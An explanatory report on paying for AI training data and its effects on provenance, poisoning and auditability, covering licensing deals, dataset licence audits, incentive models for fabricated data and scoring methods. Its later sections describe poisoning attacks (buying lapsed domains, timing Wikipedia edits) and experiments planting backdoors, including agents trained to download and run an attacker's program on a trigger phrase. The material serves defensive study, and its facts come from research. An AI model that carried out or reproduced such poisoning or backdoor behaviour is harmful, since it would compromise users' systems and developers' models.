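# How paying for training data affects its provenance, its exposure to poisoning and its auditability

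## What AI developers buy and what payment could change

Training data is the text, images, sound, video and human judgements that an AI model learns from. Developers of large models took most of theirs from the public web, where copying a page costs almost nothing and its author usually never finds out. They now pay for a growing share of their data. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) link this change to laboratories running out of public material, and record purchases worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The sellers include newspapers, book publishers, photo libraries, discussion forums and companies that hire people to write or grade answers.

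It is unclear whether paying for data makes it more trustworthy. A purchase usually leaves a receipt and a seller whom the buyer can sue, which should make the data easier to trace and safer to use. But payment also gives people a reason to supply data that only resembles what the buyer ordered. And because companies tend to keep their contracts secret, a developer may learn from a deal exactly where a million articles came from without anyone else getting that information.

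### One post, from its author to a model

Suppose a retired plumber answers a question on a home-repair forum about how to bleed a radiator. The plumber owns the copyright in the answer and so is its rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright or other rights in a work. The forum is an aggregator, which is a platform, publisher or broker that sells data made by many other people. It sells a bulk copy of its posts to a data broker, also an aggregator, which deletes the usernames, removes duplicates and resells the rest to an AI developer.

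The developer filters the posts again and adds them to its training corpus, which is all the data used to train a model, both in the first large-scale training and in later, smaller rounds called fine-tuning. In one fine-tuning round, the developer pays people to pick the better of two answers the model gave about radiators. Their choices, called preference data, are also part of the corpus.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it, on what terms someone obtained it and what anyone did to it afterwards. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term similarly, for a dataset's sourcing, creation and licensing history and its characteristics. In the plumber's case, part of this record was lost at the broker. The developer can still establish that the post came from the forum, but not who wrote it or whether that person agreed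 to the sale.

A perfect record would still not show whether the advice is good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, gives the example of a weather site. Software can prove that a report came from the site but not that it is raining, so users have to rely on the site's reputation. An attestation, which is a signed statement about data, has the same limit because the signature shows only who made the claim. A warranty is a seller's contractual promise that a fact is true, for example that the seller has the right to sell the data. Its advantage is that the buyer can claim compensation if the promise is false, but a broker can give a warranty in good faith about something it never checked.

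Poisoning means putting data into a corpus on purpose to change how the trained model behaves. A rival manufacturer might tamper with the radiator post, or plant new ones, to teach the model to call a certain valve dangerous. If the model does so only when a particular phrase appears in the question, the planted behaviour is a backdoor. Fabrication means submitting false, copied or machine-made data as genuine in order to be paid, with no aim of changing the model. If the forum paid for each answer, a user who pasted in chatbot text under the name of a retired plumber would be fabricating. Fabricated answers can also damage a model, but fabricators will give up once getting past the checks costs more than the answers earn, while a poisoner may be willing to lose money.

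Auditability is how far someone other than the developer can check claims about what a model was trained on. If the developer in this example kept an excellent internal log but refused to show it to the plumber, a regulator or a researcher, its corpus would have good provenance but poor auditability.

### Forms of payment

Five arrangements recur in the market and in proposals for changing it.

- A lump-sum licence is a fixed price for the use of an archive, usually for a set period. News Corp agreed to about $250 million over five years from OpenAI, according to Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*.
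- Piece-rate work pays a person for each item made or task finished. Scale AI pays crowd workers to label data and sells the labelled sets to developers.
- A usage-based royalty rises and falls with how much the buyer uses the material. The money may come from a royalty pool, a sum divided among contributors according to a measure of use or contribution. Yahoo became the first company to take such a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search, as Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported in November.
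- A collective licence is one agreement that covers the works of many rightsholders, negotiated by a body that represents them. The Swedish music society STIM announced one for AI in September 2025, which Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* lists among a few early efforts; licences of this kind for training remain rare in the European Union.
- A data dividend pays members of the public for the value of their data, either equally or in proportion to contribution. Gyeonggi Province (2020), in South Korea, credited 120 won, roughly ten US cents, to each of 360,000 local-currency cards out of profits from card-transaction data.

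Real deals combine these arrangements. HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 a title and split the fee evenly with authors, and News Corp took part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services. The Yahoo licence is both collective and usage-based.

The last three forms also have less of a track record in training than the first two. Gyeonggi's payment had nothing to do with AI models, and Yahoo pays for pages that its search product uses to answer questions. Training is also becoming a smaller part of what publishers sell, according to a log of 99 agreements kept by Rob Kelly and described in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A count of pages used in answers is useful, but a developer could keep one carefully and still not know where half its training corpus came from.

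### What money might improve, and what it might spoil

When a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) picks up the radiator post, the developer has no one to ask about it. When a developer buys data, the seller has a name and a bank account. The invoice records what the seller delivered and when, and the contract can include warranties. Payment can also cover the cost of checking the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that labelling platforms take a fee for coordination, quality assurance and liability before they pay individual workers.

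A contract can give the seller the right to inspect the buyer's records and systems. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licenses published works in the UK on behalf of their rightsholders. Its terms for workplace use of generative AI allow it to make such inspections up to twice a year, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. These terms cover staff who feed articles into AI tools. They do not cover training, for which CLA planned a separate opt-in licence for text in 2026. Nobody gains an inspection right when a crawler copies their page, but the CLA's terms show that organisations will accept inspection as a condition of a licence.

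A buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but a buyer who has examined it may already have a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. They also describe a problem they call legal opacity, which is that a buyer cannot tell from a file whether its author consented or whether the seller cleared the rights. So the buyer often pays before knowing much about the data and relies on the seller's word for the rest.

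That matters more because sellers have a reason to cheat. Schneier on Security's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, which proposes a dividend for every American, rejects payment in proportion to the words or images people create, because people would then produce "endless drivel" or have AI write it for them. This is a prediction about incentives, not a measurement, but it applies to any scheme that pays by volume. An unpaid crawl also picks up plenty of rubbish, including spam written to win search traffic, but it doesn't pay anyone to make more.

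The secrecy of these deals is easier to document. Condé Nast's multi-year licence with Meta became public in November 2026 because the publisher's former chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed it (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Of the 73 publicly known deals that Jia and colleagues collected, 57 had no disclosed price, and the collection excludes any deals that were never announced or leaked.

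Jia and colleagues also describe how data that reaches a developer through an aggregator tends to lose details of its licence, collection method and consent each time someone copies it onward. Reddit had taken in $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues think a one-off buyout makes matters worse, because people who have already been paid in full, or were never paid, have no financial stake in keeping the data accurate, maintaining consent records or watching for misuse. This seems right for a forum's contributors, but the argument is weaker for a publisher on a five-year licence, which may want the licence renewed.

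### The baseline: data collected without payment

These costs and benefits need to be compared with those of unpaid data, which is poorly documented. In the most cited study of that documentation, from October 2023, Mahari and colleagues, a team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. The study covered fine-tuning datasets that people share freely on hosting sites, not raw crawls of the web. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find and looked for one that the dataset's creators had attached to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the results by permitted use (commercial, non-commercial or academic only) and compared them with what the hosting sites displayed.

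The sites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After their own search, the annotators could not find a licence for about 30%. By the audit's counts, they found a licence for 60% to 69% of the datasets that a site had listed without one, so in most of these cases the author had set terms that the site did not show.

The audit's other headline figure, an error rate above 50%, varies widely by site. Among datasets that had a licence label, the label was in the wrong category 54% of the time on Hugging Face, the main public library of models and datasets, 33% of the time on GitHub and 14% on Papers with Code. Many of the wrong labels were more permissive than the terms the datasets' creators had set. Mahari and colleagues suspect that contributors saw the licence on a project's code and assumed it covered the data. Records of the text's original sources were also often missing after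 several rounds of repackaging, and volunteers had to read about 500 papers to identify those sources.

That was three years ago, and labelling was already improving. Only 12% of the datasets released in 2023 came without a licence, compared with roughly 50% to 80% in the years before 2022. But a label alone is a poor record of a dataset's licence. The common permissive licences allow almost any reuse, provided that the licence text and copyright notice accompany the work. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that the full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets they examined with these labels.

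*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, traced licence terms through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application built on the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. Where all three links had one, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category that imposed real obligations survived less than 7% of the time. The study could not cover most models on Hugging Face, because only 7.1% declare their training data, and nobody knows whether licences are handled better or worse in the rest.

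The missing paperwork can be expensive, as Books3 shows. The dataset held 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under the permissive MIT licence, and developers who trained on it released models under their own terms. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court then held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026. The company's liability depended on how it had obtained the books, which is a question of provenance.

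Both studies find that the losses occur when data changes hands, which also happens with paid data. A developer that buys directly from a publisher relies on a single transfer, covered by a contract. If the developer instead buys from a broker who bought from a forum, the same information can be lost at either sale.

Unpaid collection also leaves a corpus open to tampering by outsiders. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on ten public image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Such a dataset is typically a fixed list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the pictures must download them from those addresses, where the contents can change. Domain registrations are short, and if an owner doesn't renew one, anyone can buy the name and serve whatever they like from the old address. The next person to download the dataset will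 then receive the new picture under the old caption.

For $60 a year, an outsider could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The team bought several lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no altered images. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images and trained a model that then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also described a second attack, on datasets built from Wikipedia. A vandal who knows when the site will take its regular snapshot can edit a page just beforehand, and the snapshot will preserve the edit even if a moderator reverses it minutes later.

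Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the lapsed-domain trick and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the recommended defence, a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. Harmless resizing also breaks the match, and at least three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still came without hashes. Buying files directly from a seller would also prevent this attack, but hashes do so for free. Neither method helps if the file was bad before it was hashed.

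Later work has moved from lapsed domains to ordinary web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that attackers do not need their own site, because a comment under someone else's article can reach a training corpus. A scan of 181,857 crawled pages detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported early evidence of state-adjacent propaganda in AI training data, which is worrying because an earlier result showed that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) documents people deliberately feeding corrupted text to AI crawlers, a hazard that developers bring on themselves by collecting text without consent.

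Unpaid public data has the advantage that outsiders can inspect it. Mahari's team could check 1,858 datasets, and Carlini's team could buy lapsed domains, because anyone could download the lists. No outsider can run either test on an archive that a developer has licensed in confidence, so the lack of similar findings about paid data is not evidence that paid data is clean.

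## What economic theory predicts about sellers of data

Outsiders can't test most of the data that developers buy, but they can work out when a seller would gain by cheating. That depends on the pay, how often the buyer catches fakes and what a caught seller loses. The simplified model below illustrates this with invented figures and is not a published result.

### When faking pays

Suppose a developer pays p dollars for each written answer to a home-repair question. A genuine answer takes c dollars' worth of a plumber's time, and faking one with a chatbot costs f dollars. The developer catches a fake with probability q. A seller who gets caught loses the payment and a deposit of B dollars, which the developer collected in advance.

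An honest plumber earns p − c on each answer, where p is the price and c is the cost of doing the work. A plumber who fakes the answer at cost f receives p if the fake gets through and loses B if it is caught, which happens with probability q. Faking therefore earns (1 − q)p − qB − f on average. For a plumber who can do the work, faking stops earning more than honest work once q reaches the honesty threshold, (c − f)/(p + B).

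Impostors who know nothing about plumbing can't do the job honestly, so their only alternative to faking it is to stay away. They do so once q reaches (p − f)/(p + B), the entry threshold. This is always higher than the honesty threshold, because plumbers take the job only if p is greater than c.

With c at $10 and f at $0.50, the thresholds are as follows.

| Pay per answer | Deposit | Honesty threshold | Entry threshold |
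|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | none | 79% | 96% |
| $24 | none | 40% | 98% |
| $12 | $50 | 15% | 19% |
| $24 | $50 | 13% | 32% |

Doubling the pay from $12 to $24 without a deposit halves the honesty threshold, because the plumber has more to lose. It also raises the entry threshold, because the job becomes more attractive to impostors. A developer that responds to poor data by paying more may therefore get better work from plumbers but also more applications from impostors. A deposit sharply lowers both thresholds, because it increases the penalty without increasing the reward.

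The prospect of future work can deter cheating in the same way as a deposit. A plumber who makes $2 on each answer and expects to write 25 more would lose $50 if banned for cheating. But a ban does little to deter someone who can open another account, so it works only if the developer knows who its sellers are.

A developer that crawls the web has none of these penalties, because it has no payment to withhold and no deposit to keep.

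Deposits can penalize honest sellers, because the people or programs that check answers make mistakes. If the developer wrongly rejects a share r of genuine answers, an honest plumber loses money on average once r exceeds (p − c)/(p + B). At $12 an answer, that limit is 17% without a deposit and 3% with a $50 deposit. A deposit large enough to keep impostors out can therefore drive plumbers away too, unless the checks are very accurate. False alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest, because a plumber who might lose the deposit either way has less reason to do the work. The honesty threshold therefore applies to q − r, not to q alone.

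The honesty threshold is much higher for a seller who profits from poisoning. If the seller gains G from an outside source when planted data gets through, the threshold becomes (c − f + G)/(p + B + G). With $12 pay, a $50 deposit and an outside gain of $1,000, it rises from 15% to 95%. The saving on labour then hardly matters, because an attacker who did the full $10 of work would still make more than an honest seller unless the developer caught 94% of such attempts.

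If the developer's checks caught 19% of bad answers, which is enough to deter ordinary fakers, the developer would need a deposit of about $4,300 per answer to deter this attacker. That figure assumes the checks catch poisoned answers as often as fake ones, but a competent answer written around the planted text will look much like an honest plumber's.

Some buyers can hardly check the data they buy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that the verification paradox causes severe adverse selection, in which good sellers leave a market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a genuine answer is worth $20 to the developer, a fake is worth nothing and half of all answers are fake. The developer should pay no more than $10 an answer, which barely covers the plumber's time. If the share of fakes rises, that maximum price falls, so plumbers stop writing and only fakes remain.

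### Paying for what data adds to a model

A developer that pays per answer also pays for filler. Under several proposals, each seller would instead receive a share that depends on how much their data improves a model.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) proposes a market in which buyers pay for better predictions. In its example, shops sell records of how many people walk past, and a logistics company offers $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in its demand forecasts. The market trains a model on the shops' data, charges the company for the gain in accuracy and divides the money among the shops. The company receives only the forecasts, so it can't copy the data and doesn't need to judge it in advance, but it also can't examine where the data came from. The paper assumes that sellers can't change the quality of what they supply, so it doesn't account for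 sellers who fabricate data.

To divide the money, they start from the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Imagine the sellers adding their data one at a time, and note how much the model's accuracy rises as each one joins. A seller's Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of joining. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to the whole sum.
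- Sellers who contribute equally receive equal amounts.
- A seller whose data never helps receives nothing.
- A seller's payments for two tasks add up to the payment for both together.

Each additional seller doubles the number of combinations to test, so a real market would have to estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which sellers' data could be added.

If two sellers have identical data, the Shapley value splits the credit for it equally, because whichever seller joins first gets all the credit and each is first in half of the possible orders. A simpler rule, which pays each seller according to how much accuracy falls when their data is removed, would give both zero, because removing either one changes nothing.

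This makes fraud possible. If A registers the same data again under a second name, three accounts hold identical data and each is first in a third of the orders. A now collects 2/3 of the money and B only 1/3, although the model is no better than before. With nine accounts against B's one, A would collect nine tenths. Fraudsters in music streaming similarly inflate play counts to enlarge their share of a royalty pool.

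Agarwal and colleagues propose shrinking each seller's share according to how closely the data resembles everything else on sale. In the example, they divide a share by e (about 2.72) for each other identical dataset. A then receives 1/(2e), or 18% of the money, when honest and a total of 2/(3e²), or 9%, after copying, so A no longer gains by copying.

The drawback is that the market no longer pays out everything it collects. Two honest sellers with the same data receive 37% between them, and the rest goes to neither. The penalty also falls on sellers who copied nothing. When A makes a copy, B's share drops from 18% to 4.5%. A seller willing to lose money could use copies to ruin a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues proved that part of this drawback is unavoidable, because no rule can both pay out the whole sum and resist copying as long as sellers are anonymous.

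Burnat and Davidson (2026) show in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that a seller can gain from extra accounts even without copying anything. Suppose a model works only if it has both A's data and B's, so each seller receives half the payment. If A divides its data between two accounts so that the model needs the data from all three accounts, each account receives a third, and A receives 2/3 in total. A penalty for similarity would not prevent this, because no two files are alike. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every registered account its exact Shapley value and also stop sellers from profiting by opening more accounts.

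Making accounts expensive discourages sellers from opening extra ones. In this example, the first extra account raises A's share by 1/6 of the total and the second by 1/12. A would open only one if each extra account cost a tenth of the total, and none if each cost a fifth.

To deal with copies, Burnat and Davidson also tested a method that groups similar submissions, keeps one representative of each group and calculates shares for groups instead of accounts. In simulated markets, cheats who submitted copies and near-copies earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under grouping. To catch a seller who divides data between accounts without copying it, a buyer would still need evidence of who controls the accounts, such as identity checks or signs that two accounts belong to the same seller.

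Grouping fixes only the payments. If the developer then trains its model on the original submissions, repeated material still gets extra weight, which would help a poisoner.

Another approach relies on the order in which people produced the data. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) compares the ordinary Shapley value with a version that credits original data before anything derived from it. Under the ordinary version, the original group's share fell to one half when a duplicate group joined and to one third when a second one did. Under the order-aware version, the duplicates earned nothing and the original group kept its full share. The order-aware version requires a trustworthy record of which data came first, so a developer can't count on payment by contribution to create the good provenance that the payments depend on.

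These payments are also hard to audit. The developer measures accuracy on held-out examples called a validation set, and *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that the values change with the make-up of that set, even when all its examples come from the same source as the training data. Whoever chooses the examples therefore affects who gets paid. A seller who suspects an error can't recalculate the payment without the validation set, the training method and everybody else's data. Sellers can also manipulate the measurement. Wang, Deng and colleagues inflated contribution-based payments by slightly altering real data (*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, 2024).

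### Scoring answers that have no answer key

Preference data poses a different problem, because often nobody can say for certain which of two chatbot replies is better. Peer prediction, a method proposed in 2005, scores workers by how their answers relate to other workers' answers. It is designed to make honest effort the most profitable strategy even though the buyer never learns the truth.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a scoring method that gives workers a bonus for agreeing on the same question and a penalty for agreeing across two different questions. Suppose workers label comments as toxic or harmless, half of the comments are toxic, and two careful workers are each right 90% of the time. Their labels match 82% of the time on the same comment and 50% of the time, by chance, on different comments, so their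 average score is the difference, 0.32. A worker who labels at random, or who always answers "harmless", matches equally often in both comparisons and scores zero on average.

The method fails if workers share a source of easy answers. Two workers who paste in the same AI model's labels without reading the comments will agree on every comment, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the careful workers' score.

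Zhang and colleagues fix this by having the buyer label the comments with an AI model too. The scoring compares only comments that received the same label from the buyer's model. Two workers who copied this model will both have answered "toxic" for every comment it called toxic, so they match as often across different comments as on the same one, and they score zero. If the model is right 80% of the time, the two careful workers still score about 0.20, because they agree on which comments the model mislabeled.

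In practice the copies aren't perfect, since a model can give different answers to the same question. To rule out every form of cheating, the buyer's AI labels would have to account for all the similarity between the cheats' labels, and for any connection between those labels and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions with five language models and found that neither generally held. Some similarity remained even when the buyer and the cheat used the same model.

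A weaker condition did generally hold when the buyer and the cheats used the same model: after allowing for the AI labels, human workers agreed with one another more than the AI-generated answers agreed with each other or with the humans. Under that condition, workers do better by being honest than by simple cheating, such as copying the AI or answering at random on some of the questions. It does not protect against workers who read the question and then blend their own view with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues think such strategies are too complicated for lazy workers and look more like malice, but a poisoner might use them.

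They then simulated crowds in which some workers copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some mostly gave the most common answer. One of the real datasets behind the simulation had 10,461 preference comparisons between pairs of AI replies. They measured how often each method ranked a random honest worker above a random cheat, where chance would give 50%. On the preference data, the new method averaged 85% and the older one 70%. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the older method scored 43% or less, so it ranked cheats above honest workers more often than not, while the new method stayed at about 77%. On toxicity labels the two were nearly equal, at 91% and 89%.

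Even the better method gave some of the original workers lower scores than the average cheat. These workers may have had harder questions, or they may have cheated too, since the experiment simply assumed that the original labels were honest. A buyer who withheld pay based on these scores would punish some honest people, which is the false-alarm problem in the plumbing example. The method also needs different people to notice the same things that the AI misses. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, is several generations old, and newer models may miss fewer of them.

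Outright collusion defeats this scoring method. Suppose a group of workers agree to answer "toxic" whenever a comment has an even number of words. Their answers will always match on the same comment and match half the time on different comments, which gives them a score of 0.5. The buyer's AI labels don't help, because they are unrelated to the number of words.

### Comparing each seller's data with everyone else's

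Peer prediction suits workers who answer the same questions. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) develops a related method for sellers who each bring their own dataset. The method is named after a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source.

Suppose the sellers supply written questions and the buyer looks at their length. The scoring then works like this:

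1. Pick one question at random from the other sellers' data. Say it has 12 words.
2. Work out what share of the other sellers' remaining questions have 12 words or fewer. Say it is 60%.
3. Estimate the same share from this seller's data. Say it is 55%.
4. Square the difference, which gives a penalty of 0.0025.

For real text or images, the buyer uses an AI model to turn each item into hundreds of numbers, repeats the steps for each number and averages the penalties.

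The proof assumes that all sellers draw their data independently from the same source and that all the other sellers are honest. In the main version, the buyer must also say in advance how likely each possible source is. In step 3, the method then uses the seller's data to make the best estimate that probability theory allows. Changing the data can only make this estimate worse on average, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller can do better by cheating while the others stay honest. Sellers also do strictly better by supplying more genuine data, except when more data would reveal nothing new.

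That version is hard to use for text and images, so Clinton and colleagues offer a simpler one that takes the share in step 3 directly from the seller's data. Its guarantee is only approximate. If a seller has n items and the buyer compares them with m items from the other sellers, lying can reduce the expected penalty by at most ¼(1/n + 1/m). This limit shrinks as the datasets grow, but it is also the largest penalty that an honest seller could expect. With large datasets, honest sellers therefore have little to gain by lying, but the guarantee does not ensure that liars will lose much.

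The experiments tested whether sellers would lose anything by adding fake data. A simulated seller had 500 real questions about encyclopedia articles and used a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, to write 500 more in the same style. The average penalty rose from 0.0003 for the real questions alone to 0.0011 for the mixture. For a seller who added 1,000 AI-generated photographs of flowers to 1,000 real ones, the penalty rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Three simpler statistical tests also gave the fakes higher penalties in these experiments, although a seller could fool each of them in a simulation with yes-or-no data.

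The penalties are small in money terms. Clinton and colleagues describe one payment scheme that gives each seller an equal share of the budget, multiplied by one minus the penalty. If a buyer applied that formula to the text experiment, a seller due $100 would lose about eight cents by submitting fakes. That is far too little to offset a $10 difference in labour costs, so a buyer would have to magnify the penalties, which would also magnify random errors. The fakes also came from small models, and better models should produce fakes that are harder to distinguish from real data.

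The two assumptions also cause problems. A plumber who works only on Victorian steam heating might submit accurate answers that look nothing like anyone else's, and the method would score them as dishonest, even though they may be just what the developer lacks. The penalty proposed by Agarwal and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it falls on data that resembles what others sell. A buyer that wants both honest and varied data can't get it from either formula alone.

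The proof also covers only cases where a single seller cheats. If most sellers generate their answers with the same AI model, the fakes become the standard of comparison and a seller with genuine data receives the larger penalty. This can happen without a conspiracy, since sellers may independently choose the same popular chatbot.

The method can miss small amounts of poison because it is designed to detect datasets that are unusual as a whole, and a careful attacker would leave almost all of the dataset unchanged. If a seller changes 10 documents out of 10,000, none of the shares that the method compares can move by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

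### Simulated markets

Online shops publish ratings to deal with doubtful sellers. In *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025) simulated ten years of a data market with 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers, using five rating systems and then none. Every rating system raised revenue but slightly lowered the average quality of the data. The simulated buyers could judge quality directly, so without ratings they chose on quality and price, while ratings let sellers profit from their reputations. Real buyers often can't see quality, which is why they need ratings. The simulation also left out sellers who set out to cheat, and Yamamoto and Hayashi did not test how much the results depended on the simulation's settings.

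In *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026) simulated a data market with fraudulent sellers. They tested the effect of a proposed Japanese certifying body, the Data Credit Guarantee Organization, which would check sellers' identities, inspect data before each sale and share records of past fraud. Sugiyama works for the Data Society Alliance, which promotes the idea. When 30% of the simulated sellers were fraudulent, 29.7% of purchased data was fraudulent without the body and 0.1% with it. A large improvement was almost certain because the simulation assumes that inspection catches 90% of fraudulent data and never rejects an honest seller.

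The results of removing one function at a time are more informative. Without identity checks, fraudulent data rose to 1.0% of purchases, and to 4.1% if banned sellers always came back under new names. Without inspection before the sale, the figure was 1.4%, and each fraudulent seller harmed an average of 3.0 buyers per round instead of 1.2, because one seller can sell copies of the same bad file to many buyers. Shared records warn only later buyers, so the first ones depend on inspection for protection. Even with inspection, the body's certificate, like any attestation, would not show that the data was true.

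In a second simulation, Mano and colleagues let sellers decide whether to join the certification body. About 68% of honest sellers joined, and fraudulent data fell to 2.1% of purchases. Honest sellers who stayed out sold almost nothing, because buyers preferred certified data. Once the body was established, members stayed even when the fee rose so high that they earned slightly less than if the body had never existed.

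## Experiments on how much poisoned data it takes to alter a model

A developer could probably tolerate a small share of fabricated data, since a few fakes in a large corpus mostly waste money. Far smaller amounts of poisoned data may be enough to alter a model, and researchers have poisoned their own models to find out how much it takes.

None of these experiments compares paid data with unpaid data. The researchers inserted the bad data themselves, so the results show its effect once it is in a corpus, but not how often a crawler, a publisher or a contractor would let it in. The results also show how much access an attacker needs. The access an attacker has depends on their role. A content supplier, such as a publisher or a freelance writer, controls documents, while an annotator controls judgements about text that someone else wrote. A vendor that runs a whole labelling project can change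 anything it delivers.

### Poisoned documents in large-scale training

The best-known result concerns content suppliers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the main runs, the corpus held about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens.

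The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They then had each model continue 300 passages with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, because by that point the text was noticeably degraded.

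The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack was about equally effective on both. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smallest models made little difference.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number stays at 250, an attacker doesn't need to be a large supplier, and a developer that buys from more suppliers to train a bigger model gives more people the opportunity to poison it.

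Souly and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the share. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

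Both backdoors are crude, and the team measured them straight after the poisoned training, whereas developers normally train a model much further before releasing it. In a small test of further training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But they knew which misbehaviour to train against, unlike a developer who has unknowingly bought poisoned data.

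### What survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then put them through three more stages using clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preference data, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark. The resulting agents carried out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer, and the backdoor made them download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

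The experiment tested two kinds of trigger, a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent will encounter it and ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. The agent attempted each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times, and a prompt counted if any attempt produced the malicious command. The table gives the share of prompts that counted, measured after all the training stages.

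| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | rare | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 250 | ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | rare | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | ordinary | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 50,000 | rare | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | rare | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| about 500,000 | ordinary | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. Training on half a million, or 0.1% of the corpus, produced a dangerous agent. When the trigger was ordinary text, the 4B model issued the command in about half of single attempts.

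Each figure for 50,000 documents or fewer comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. At the highest dose, the results for three 1.7B models trained in the same way with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. The 20.8% in the middle of the table may therefore be due to chance, and so may the drop from 1.4% to 0.8% when the 4B model received more poison.

The developer would not have detected the poisoning by testing the finished model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they never issued the malicious command in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests.

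The two studies' results for 250 documents may differ for several reasons. The simplest is that one backdoor was harder to create than the other. One only had to make a model produce gibberish, while the other had to make an agent reproduce one exact command in a setting that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

Another is the later training, although it did not simply remove the poison's effect. With half a million documents and the rare trigger, the 4B model's rate rose from 0.4% before the later stages to 13.1% after the first of them, because the model had to learn to act as an agent before the backdoor could show. The two remaining stages changed the rate only modestly. The zeros for 250 documents could therefore mean that the model never learned the backdoor.

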